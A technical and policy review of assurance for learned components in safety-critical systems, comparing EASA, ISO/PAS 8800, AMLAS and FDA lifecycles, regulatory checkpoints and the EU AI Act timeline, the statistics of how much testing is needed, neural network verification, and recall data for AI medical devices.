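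Shadow operation avoids some of these problems. The new version processes real inputs while the old one remains in control. Tesla tests new networks this way in customers' cars. For a device like Fibresolve, clinicians would see only the old version's results, so the new version's mistakes would not affect patients. Specialists would examine the cases on which the two versions disagree, which would be about 100 in 3,000 patients at Fibresolve's rate of one in 30. However, they would not see cases that both versions get wrong, and the trial could not show how clinicians would react to the new results.

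In a staged release, the company gives an update to a few users first and expands only if the indicators stay within their limits. This limits the damage from a bad update, but it detects rare problems poorly. Suppose people use a device a million times a month, and an update raises the rate of serious harm from one in 100,000 uses to three. If 1% of use is on the new version, the company should expect 0.3 serious harms from it in the first month, with about a 74% chance of none. A first month without serious harm is therefore weak evidence that the update hasn't made rare harms more frequent. Releasing the update to everyone would make the problem much easier to see, with about 30 serious harms in the month instead of ten, but about 20 more people would be hurt.

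The company and the regulator can also agree before release which results will stop the expansion, force a rollback or require a new approval. After release, the company has customers to lose and may find reasons to keep going, so agreeing in advance counters some of that commercial pressure. Someone with access to the data and the power to withdraw the update must enforce these limits. Monitoring cannot replace the tests before release, because even if the locomotive's update were withdrawn immediately after a collision, it would be too late for the person on the track.

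## Where the approaches agree and disagree, phase by phase

A developer can follow several of these approaches at once, but they require different evidence at different times. The table compares four of them across the seven reference phases. It has no column for limiting the learned component's safety role because engineers can make that design choice under any of the four.

| Phase coming to an end | EASA process | ISO/PAS 8800 | AMLAS | FDA approach |
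|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Hazard analysis, failure limits and an assurance level, all from the existing aircraft process | Nothing of its own; ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 supply the hazard analysis | Nothing; the system's safety engineers supply the hazard analysis | Nothing until the application |
| Safety requirements and ODD | Requirements and an ODD for the constituent; a safety review of derived requirements | AI safety requirements, with reasons why meeting them satisfies the vehicle's requirements | Requirements that testers can measure on a model; results of validating them | Nothing until the application |
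| Data | Sources of the data; a check that they cover the ODD; three separate sets | Dataset requirements with links to AI safety requirements; a dataset safety analysis | Data requirements with reasons; three datasets; validation results | Nothing until the application |
| Training | A record of design choices; a reproducible training process; generalisation bounds | Reasons for the choice of model | A log of design decisions; internal test results | Nothing until the application |
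| Model verification | Performance and robustness results, before and after conversion to the aircraft's computer | Results against the AI safety requirements; a safety analysis of the AI system | Results on data the model has not met; reasons for the choice of tests | Nothing until the application |
| Integration and system validation | Tests of the whole system; a check that tests cover every requirement and the ODD | The assurance argument, including any requirement the model fails to meet | Integration tests; logs of assumptions and known errors; the completed argument | The whole application: risks, data, model, test results and, if the manufacturer wants one, a PCCP |
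| Operation, change and retirement | Nothing in the W itself; changes need a new approval | Data from the road; periodic reviews of the argument; new approval for a modified AI system | Results of monitoring the logged assumptions | The manufacturer's own test results for updates within a PCCP; a new application for other significant changes |

The approaches agree most about data. All four call for developers to keep test data separate from training, and all except the FDA approach tie the data to safety requirements before training begins. They differ more on training itself, where EASA asks for generalisation bounds while PAS 8800 and AMLAS accept recorded reasons and test results. All four also rely on conventional hazard analysis. If a team overlooks something in that analysis, such as fitters kneeling beside the track, none of the later evidence in the table is designed to reveal the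 omission.

The approaches also differ in when they would catch a problem. The invented locomotive's first dataset had only 60 encounters with people kneeling at night. A team that followed Hawkins's PAS 8800 example would find this gap in the data phase, by checking every viable combination of conditions. EASA's suggested evaluation of every pair of conditions would expose it by the end of the second verification. Under AMLAS, finding it would depend on how the data team defined completeness, and then on the independent testers. If the only outside review came with an application, as at the FDA, the reviewer would see the gap only after the company had built the whole product, and only if the company reported results for that combination.

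### What published mappings left out

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), an early comparison of lifecycles, sorts research techniques into three parts of a V-model: development, acquisition and sustainment. For example, it puts methods for learning from human feedback under development and methods for monitoring a fielded system under sustainment. The map starts at system design, so it has no techniques for the concept and requirements phases.

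Ellis and colleagues found no framework for judging how thorough or effective the techniques were. They also noted that much research on AI safety used agents in artificial environments instead of physical robots. They concentrated on vehicles with separate components for perception and planning, partly because each component's responsibilities are clear. Their map is therefore less useful for a car in which one network turns camera images directly into steering.

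The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) compared AMLAS with its own *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* and concluded that its objectives suitably covered AMLAS's topics. But it did not compare six of AMLAS's 18 objectives, one in each stage, which concern the safety argument. The club lets developers choose the form of their argument, so leaving these objectives out is consistent with its purpose, but they are the part of AMLAS that explains why the evidence is good enough.

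The club does not separate model development from model verification. It describes verification data as a means of assurance independent of the development team, but its definition allows that data to overlap with the developers' data. A team could therefore follow the club's objectives without a clear checkpoint at which testers take over a frozen model.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) combines ISO 26262, AMLAS and ISO 21448 into seven stages and adds clauses from PAS 8800. It divides operation into runtime monitoring and incident investigation, but has no stage for integration and system validation. It focuses mainly on evidence that explains a model's behaviour. It derives 19 criteria from the standards and assesses whether six kinds of explanation method could in principle satisfy them.

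PAS 8800 describes a chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to an AI error. SHAP, the most common explanation method in a survey of 84 papers on automated driving, often produces the wrong kind of evidence for this because it ranks inputs by how much they contributed to a prediction. In one failure, it ranked the real cause, brightness, eighth, and even a better ranking would not have shown how brightness led to the error.

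Priyadershi and colleagues gave each method two points for each criterion it satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. At the hazard identification stage, a structural causal model, which represents causes as arrows between variables, scored eight out of eight, while the best method without a causal model scored three. Causal methods also had a clear lead in data management and incident investigation, but not at the other four stages.

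This result depends on a strict interpretation of "causal", as Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge. A fault tree that engineers draw by hand also shows a chain of causes, and it needs none of the six methods. The paper's own experiment gives another reason for caution. Priyadershi and colleagues degraded 1,996 driving clips in seven ways and fitted a causal model to the results. The model linked brightness, darkness and image noise to changes in the car's path, but missed fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. A simple comparison of clean and degraded clips detected an effect for all seven. A reviewer who checked only that there was a causal diagram would have accepted one that omitted four of these effects.

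ISO/IEC 5338, published in 2023, is the generic international standard for AI lifecycles. It adapts existing systems and software processes to AI, and adds processes for acquiring knowledge, preparing data and continuously validating a system in operation. Because it covers film recommendation services as well as trains, it has no integrity levels and no criteria for acceptable risk. A company can use it to organise the work, but needs a safety standard to judge whether the resulting system is safe enough.

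*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) proposes a three-phase process for the US Department of Defense. Teams prepare for assurance by defining their claims and how reviewers will decide whether to accept them, establish it by repeatedly testing and improving the system, and maintain it in service. A system leaves the second phase when the relevant stakeholders accept the argument that it will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. This one decision takes the place of four checkpoints in the reference lifecycle, from data to system validation, although teams can hold earlier reviews.

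Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because separate reviews can miss dangers that cross their boundaries. For example, security testers might look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability, and neither would notice that a doctored sensor input could make the robot move dangerously. But the proposal sets no pass criteria and assigns no roles. Developers must set the criteria themselves, with guidance from their organisation, so they may end up writing the rules for their own approval.

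### Who can stop a project

Evidence protects the public better if somebody outside the company can reject it. In the European Union, that outsider may be a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The table does not cover permission for clinical trials and road tests.

| Product | During development | Before release | Changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|
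| Aircraft in the EU | EASA, which can review planning, development and verification | EASA | EASA, or an organisation it has approved for minor changes |
| Medical device in the EU | The company's own managers | A notified body, for all but the lowest-risk devices | A notified body, for significant changes |
| Medical device in the US | The company's own managers; the FDA gives advice on request | The FDA, unless the device is exempt | The manufacturer, within a PCCP; the FDA, for other significant changes |
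| Car in the EU | The company's own managers | A national type-approval authority | The same authority, for changes that affect the approval |
| Car in the US | The company's own managers | Nobody outside the company | The manufacturer; the federal road safety agency can order a recall |
| US military system under the proposal by Kapusta and colleagues | Whoever the assurance plan names | Whoever the assurance plan names | Whoever the assurance plan names |

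Outside aviation, companies usually run the checkpoints for data, training and model verification themselves. A strong internal board can stop a project at any of these checkpoints, but its members work for a company that wants to sell the product. PAS 8800 and AMLAS describe what evidence to produce but give no outsider the power to reject it.

An outside authority that becomes involved only at the end of development can still refuse approval. But collecting more data is so expensive by then that both the authority and the developer have a reason to look for a cheaper remedy, such as a warning in the manual.

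### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act adds legal duties to these lifecycles for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as managing critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because EU product law requires outside assessment of the system itself or of a product in which it is a safety component.

The duties cover most of the reference lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks throughout. The training, validation and test data must meet quality criteria. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment before release. Afterwards, it must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents.

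Few of these duties set a number that a system must reach. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translated them into checks on data, models, processes and finished products. They distinguish controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure behaviour. All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over at any time, but none measures whether operators do so quickly enough to prevent an accident. Five of the seven checks on robustness are tests, but only one of the seven applies to the model itself.

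#### Products under sector law

The Act applies directly to some products, including medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. Their manufacturers follow the usual assessment procedure, with the Act's requirements added. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of these requirements it will relax where product law already gives equal or better protection.

For aircraft, cars and trains, the EU instead has to write the requirements into each sector's own rules, which is why EASA is drafting specifications in response to the Act. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved machinery into this group, so the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

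Two European trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object to this change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. They argue that technical standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee, and that machinery now faces two years of regulatory uncertainty.

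The high-risk rules for other products are also delayed until August 2028, but they will start automatically. The machinery requirements will exist only if the Commission writes them in time and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects.

Ståhl and Romani also fear that legislators will narrow the definition of a safety component. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The forklift's emergency brake clearly still counts as a safety component. A network that chooses a vehicle's speed to save fuel is harder to classify if a conventional monitor limits what it can do. Its provider could argue that a failure would endanger nobody because the monitor would limit its effects. Developers have a similar incentive to claim usage level D.

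#### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed the high-risk duties:

- 2 December 2027: systems that are high-risk because of their use.
- 2 August 2028: high-risk products and safety components under EU product law. The Commission's new requirements for machinery must also apply by this date.
- 2 August 2030: high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market when the rules began.

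One reason for the postponement is that the technical standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system itself, which the quality management standard does not.

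A further exemption lets a manufacturer that sells one unit before the deadline keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to release a system in July 2028 and then leave its design unchanged. If retraining counts as a significant change, a manufacturer that finds a weakness after deployment would have to bring the whole system into compliance before selling the retrained version.

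### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers themselves certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. They can then sell it without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency tests some vehicles already on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls. Some states control access to their roads. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

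A carmaker therefore faces no federal checkpoint before release, whether or not it follows PAS 8800. Supporters of self-certification can argue that it gets improvements onto the road quickly and leaves responsibility with the company that knows the system best. But under self-certification, the federal government usually discovers a dangerous weakness only after people have started driving the car.

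### Three disagreements that evidence could settle

Some of these differences reflect how much risk a society will accept, which no experiment can decide, while others are about facts. All four approaches in the table rely on tests before release, but engineers disagree about whether any practical number of tests can show that a learned component is safe enough. Regulators also disagree about whether a product needs outside approval before sale. Researchers could use records of rejected projects, accidents and recalls to check whether such checkpoints keep unsafe systems out of use or mainly produce paperwork.

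The third disagreement is about models trained by someone else. EASA, PAS 8800 and AMLAS all require evidence about data and training that the buyer of a model may be unable to get. The Safety Critical Systems Club chose not to make off-the-shelf items an explicit topic, mainly because some readers would not realise that the term includes pre-trained models. Trials with bought-in models could show whether more testing can make up for the missing records, or whether the data and training phases need a different kind of checkpoint.

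## Can testing at a checkpoint show that a system is safe enough?

The locomotive's 12,000 clean test encounters were too few to show that it met its limit of one miss in 50,000. A short calculation gives the number of clean tests needed for any component whose failures testers can count.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network misses people at an unknown rate p, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it detects everyone in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

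(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent tests with no failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

For 12,000 encounters without a miss, the bound is one miss in 4,000, 12.5 times the locomotive's limit. The table shows how many failure-free trials various limits require.

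| Claim | Limit | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| The camera network protects people on its own | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter | 150,000 encounters |
| The camera network shares the task with a radar | 2 × 10⁻³ per encounter | 1,500 encounters |
| The radar catches 99% of the people the camera misses | 10⁻² per person missed | 300 people the camera misses |
| A runway detector fails on at most one approach in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ per approach | 30,000 approaches |
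| An aircraft function almost never fails catastrophically | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours |

The radar saves less testing than the table suggests. If the camera misses one person in 500, testers need about 150,000 encounters to find 300 people it misses, the same number as for the camera alone. They could stage encounters that are difficult for the camera, such as with people in dark clothes at night, but the result would apply only to misses of that kind. The company also needs both claims to be true, and two separate 95% claims guarantee only 90% confidence in the pair. Raising that to 95% takes about 1,850 encounters for the camera and 370 for the radar.

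One observed failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the camera network misses one person during a test of 150,000 encounters, testers can no longer show that it meets the limit unless they extend the test to about 237,000 encounters with no further misses. If they decide to extend it only after seeing the miss, a network exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass and does so about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The test plan therefore has to set the rule for extending the test before testing begins. If engineers retrain the network to correct the miss, testers have to start counting encounters again from zero.

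The test also rejects many networks that meet the requirement. A network with half the allowed miss rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 150,000 encounters without a miss, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance.

### Ultra-high reliability

Flying nonstop, one aircraft would take about 342,000 years to complete three billion hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about 342 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. They also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the programs fail independently would take as much testing as proving the original claim. The radar's 300 cases show the same problem on a smaller scale.

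Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year by a different argument. If assessors know only that a system has run for some time without failure, they should give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. A thousand hours without failure is therefore weak evidence that the system will run for another million.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule to self-driving cars in 2016. In 2013, road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a fatality rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the company would probably have changed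 the software long before then.

### Why real tests are worth less than their number

Filming the locomotive's 150,000 encounters is feasible. If volunteers staged one encounter a minute, it would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of 40-hour weeks. Making the encounters independent is much harder.

Suppose the company hires 50 volunteers, each of whom takes part in 3,000 encounters, and the network cannot detect people wearing a certain kind of jacket. If one person in 100 at the depot wears that jacket, there is a 60% chance that none of the volunteers does. The network would then pass all 150,000 encounters, even though its real miss rate at the depot is 500 times the limit. For finding this weakness, the test is only as informative as one with 50 encounters, each with a different person.

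*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models such dependence by adding a second unknown, Λ, the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. When failures come in runs, the failure-free stretches between them are longer for the same average failure rate p. The chance of a failure right after a success falls to about p(1 − Λ), so testers need 3/[p(1 − Λ)] failure-free tests instead of 3/p. If Λ is 0.9, they need 1.5 million failure-free encounters for the locomotive.

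Test data may also differ from the inputs a system meets in operation. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier's generalisation error as the total probability, in operation, of all the inputs it gets wrong. This is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. It depends on how often each input occurs as well as on the network, so a network that is safe at one depot can be dangerous at another.

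*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study by engineers at GE, shows how much a network's error can vary with operating conditions. The study examines a small network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on the runway after touchdown. Its images come from a flight simulator, show a single runway, and measure 8 by 16 pixels. When trained on images from all conditions, the network had a squared error of 2.7 to 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. The average over the whole test set is about 6.4, so an airline that landed only at night would see about two and a half times the reported error. When the network was trained only on afternoon images, its error was 21 times as large at night as in the afternoon.

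For this reason, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) makes any performance guarantee conditional on checking that operating inputs fit the distribution identified during development. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to do this check, but the ones in the motor experiments missed at least a fifth of the disturbed samples.

A company can run millions of encounters in a simulator, but the rule of three then bounds only the miss rate in the simulator. Suppose one real encounter in 10,000 involves something the simulator lacks, such as steam from a leaking pipe, and the network misses the person in half of these encounters. The real miss rate is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 2.5 times the limit, regardless of how many simulated encounters the network passes. Engineers can validate the simulator by recreating real encounters in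 it and comparing the results. This will reveal common differences, such as unrealistic lighting, but not rare ones. To show that fewer than one real encounter in 50,000 involves something the simulator lacks, someone would have to watch 150,000 real encounters without seeing such a case.

### Covering the operating conditions

Testers can guard against a mismatch by testing each part of the ODD separately. If the mix of conditions changes, they can recalculate the overall failure rate from the separate results. The locomotive's test has 1,000 encounters for each of 12 combinations of conditions, so a result with no misses limits the miss rate in each to 0.3%. Showing a miss rate of at most one in 50,000 for every combination would take 1.8 million encounters in total. Good coverage makes it less likely that a condition has gone untested, but it cannot make up for too few tests.

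There is also no reliable way to tell when coverage is complete. EASA commissioned the two-year MLEAP project partly to find one. Airbus Protect and two French partners tested methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, dated May 2024, identifies more than 15 factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. No tool the team tested could isolate even some of these factors, and every method needed careful expert analysis. The methods provided some information about tables and images but nothing useful about speech. The underlying difficulty is that engineers can measure completeness objectively only if they already know everything the system will encounter and how often.

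The project's targets also show how far ordinary machine-learning performance is from safety limits. The team aimed for a 10% word error rate in transcription and 95% accuracy in damage detection. The report raises the question of what 95% accuracy means in practice and how the other 5% of results are distributed, since a system-level monitor may handle some errors but not others.

### Generalisation bounds

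The standard generalisation bound that EASA quotes is far too loose to replace a large test. Under this bound, a type of network with a VC dimension of one million would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ training images to bring the gap between training error and real error down to the locomotive's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Bounds based on test results are much tighter, but they can still be worse than the rule of three. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √(3/(2n)). For 12,000 clean encounters this gives 1.1%, about 45 times the rule of three's 0.025%. It is looser because it must hold for any measured error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is much greater. Neither method adds information to the test results, and both assume independent data from the right distribution.

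EASA's MLEAP project tested selected bounds on small example networks and then on the aviation tasks. The bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks, which the team took as a reason to trust that performance on the test data would persist. For deep networks, the results were inconclusive. MLEAP also warns that for some measures based on the size of a network's weights, a better score goes with worse generalisation.

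### Proofs about networks

Formal verification uses a proof to cover every input in a region, such as all versions of a photograph within a small range of brightness, instead of testing sampled inputs one at a time.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain the main technique, which calculates limits on a network's output layer by layer. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, so both results lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these results, so the output is always 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier treats the two results as unrelated and calculates a range of −4 to 4. If safety requires an output below 3, the network is safe, but this verifier cannot prove it. This overestimate tends to grow with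 every layer.

Better verifiers track how each result depends on the original inputs. If the limits are still too loose, they split the problem into cases and try again, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For networks made of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Memory is also a constraint, since one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks by spreading the weights over two graphics processors.

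In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the field's annual competition, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem.

| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
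| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the VGG16 tasks range from changing a single pixel of a chosen image to changing every pixel. Even a complete set of proofs would cover only images close to the chosen ones. The researchers who supplied the two vision transformers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

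Size limits may rise quickly. One of the 2026 entrants, vibecheck, came second out of 13 tools after its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. But a faster verifier would still need a specification. An engineer can specify a region around one photograph of a fitter, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a fitter. MLEAP likewise found that most of the robustness properties engineers can now verify are local. The exceptions are for systems with few inputs, like ACAS Xu, where a property can cover whole ranges of distance, speed and angle.

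One way around this is to attach a second network that generates images from a few numbers. In a competition task, the numbers are the distance to a vehicle and four values that control the surroundings. Verifiers can then check whether the first network estimates the distance correctly for every image generated from a range of these five numbers. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so engineers must show that these images resemble the real world, as they must for a simulator.

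A proof may also fail to hold on the deployed computer, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules on counterexamples because small rounding differences can change whether an output breaks a requirement.

### Credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything the company knew before the test. Assessors who have seen careful development and good results from similar systems may reasonably ask for fewer tests. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this prior confidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail.

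Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of the assessor's prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before the test, that the locomotive's miss rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, ten times better than required. The least favourable distribution puts this 90% at exactly 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the other 10% just above the limit, where a bad network is hardest to expose. After n clean encounters, the probability that the network meets its limit is

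0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1b), where a = exp(−0.000002n) and b = exp(−0.00002n).

This reaches 95% confidence after about 41,500 encounters, compared with 150,000 under the rule of three. The result depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test, one who starts at 80% needs about 87,000 encounters, and one who starts at 50% needs 164,000, more than under the rule of three.

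The 95% figure also has a different meaning in each method. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that in the classical method, a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing a clean result. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the system being tested meets the limit, given the assessor's prior confidence.

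A single miss can wipe out the benefit. A miss is strong evidence against a tiny failure rate, so the least favourable distribution now puts the 90% probability at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. If that rate is one in a billion, one miss in 41,500 encounters reduces the assessor's confidence to about 0.1%. This is harsh, but it discourages optimistic assumptions about systems that sometimes fail.

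*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence in a self-driving car's safety could make the necessary road testing feasible. Such confidence would not be enough for the strictest aircraft limit, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the failure rate was ten times lower than this limit would still need about 830 million failure-free hours.

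Researchers have extended the method to systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that applies evidence from an old version to a new one, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. For a retrained network, this assumption needs its own evidence, because the new version may miss people the old one detected.

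### What the four positions conclude

Engineers who extend the certified process accept that tests cannot show that a system meets the strictest limits. Under EASA's cap at DAL C, a target such as 10⁻⁴ per approach needs 30,000 test approaches, which is feasible provided they cover enough runways, seasons and times of day. The FAA-sponsored report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assessed assurance techniques, runtime monitors and contingency plans. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

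A safety case at least makes the shortfall explicit, so developers must either find other support for the claim or change the design. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) asked an FAA meeting what would be "sufficient evidence" that a component meets its requirements. Developers who use safety-case notation must give an answer that others can dispute, though the notation does not supply that answer.

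The test counts are the main argument of engineers who limit the learned component's role. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. This approach is harder to apply to perception, as the radar case shows.

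Paul and colleagues face the same difficulty in their hypothetical DAL A system. They accept that the network may give a wrong result for a normal-looking input, and that requirements on the network cannot prevent this. They therefore use three cameras, each with its own network, and require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the three networks share a weakness at night, they could agree on the same wrong position, and the system would not announce a failure.

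Supporters of continuing approval can collect the missing evidence in service. A thousand locomotives like the one at the depot would meet 80,000 people a year and reach 150,000 encounters in less than two years. But a network with ten times the allowed miss rate would miss about 30 people in those encounters, and about 15 of them would be harmed. Expanding the fleet in stages reduces this risk, and some researchers use the record of incident-free operation to calculate how far each stage may go. Keeping drivers aboard the locomotives until there have been enough encounters would be safer still.

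### Can process evidence fill the gap?

Authorities treat the rigour of the DO-178C process as a reason to trust conventional aircraft software. The standard assigns no failure rate to software, and the software has never had to pass a test of three billion hours. Developers of learned components can fairly ask why evidence about their own process should count for less.

One reason is that a careful team can hope to write a conventional program with no dangerous faults. Bensalem and colleagues consider this unlikely for a learned model in the real world, because its failures are so easy to find. A good process can rule out known causes of failure, such as wrong labels or leaked test data, but some errors will remain, and someone has to find out how many.

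Process evidence can still justify some prior confidence. In the example above, being 90% confident in advance shortens the locomotive's test by a factor of about 3.6. This reduction is useful, but far too small to make a 12,000-encounter test sufficient evidence, let alone to support 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Assessors would need separate evidence for the 90% figure. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of networks built by a given process meet their targets, they would need 29 comparable networks that all did so, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. They would also have to know how often each network fails in use.

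## Do checkpoints stop unsafe systems in practice?

Records of how systems fail in use are also the best evidence on whether checkpoints work, but they overrepresent checkpoints that failed. Companies seldom publish anything when a checkpoint sends a project back a phase or ends it, whereas investigators may write hundreds of pages when one fails badly. No known study compares similar projects with and without checkpoints under controlled conditions. The available evidence consists of recall statistics, accident investigations, and the record of one company that has publicly described its release process.

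### Recalls of AI medical devices

The largest numbers come from medical devices, because the FDA publishes lists of both authorised AI devices and recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the two lists in November 2024. Of 950 cleared devices, 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall. These 60 had 182 recall events, where an event is one recall number paired with one device. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. Manufacturers began 79 of the 182 (43.4%) within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research found for all devices cleared by the same route.

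Survival estimates in the same study also show recalls concentrated in the first year. These estimates allow for newer devices, such as those cleared in 2023, which had not yet had time for a late recall and can make a simple share like this one misleading. About 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so the first year accounts for about 41% of the five-year total, compared with 20% if recalls were spread evenly.

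Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. A manufacturer using this route must show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, but does not have to provide prospective evidence that the new one works in the clinic (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). Lee and colleagues checked whether the FDA's summary of each device reported any clinical validation. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

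A June 2026 follow-up by Ren, Zheng and colleagues, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a list of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

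In these raw figures, recalls were three times as common among devices without a study. Most of the difference disappears once the model adjusts for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

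Hardware probably explains part of this. Among devices that combine software with hardware, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. A scanner with built-in AI can have an electrical fault that no clinical study of its algorithm would reveal. But Ren and colleagues' method pulls weak associations towards zero, so the true effect of missing evidence may be larger than they estimated. Both studies draw on the same FDA list, so the second is more a reanalysis than an independent confirmation.

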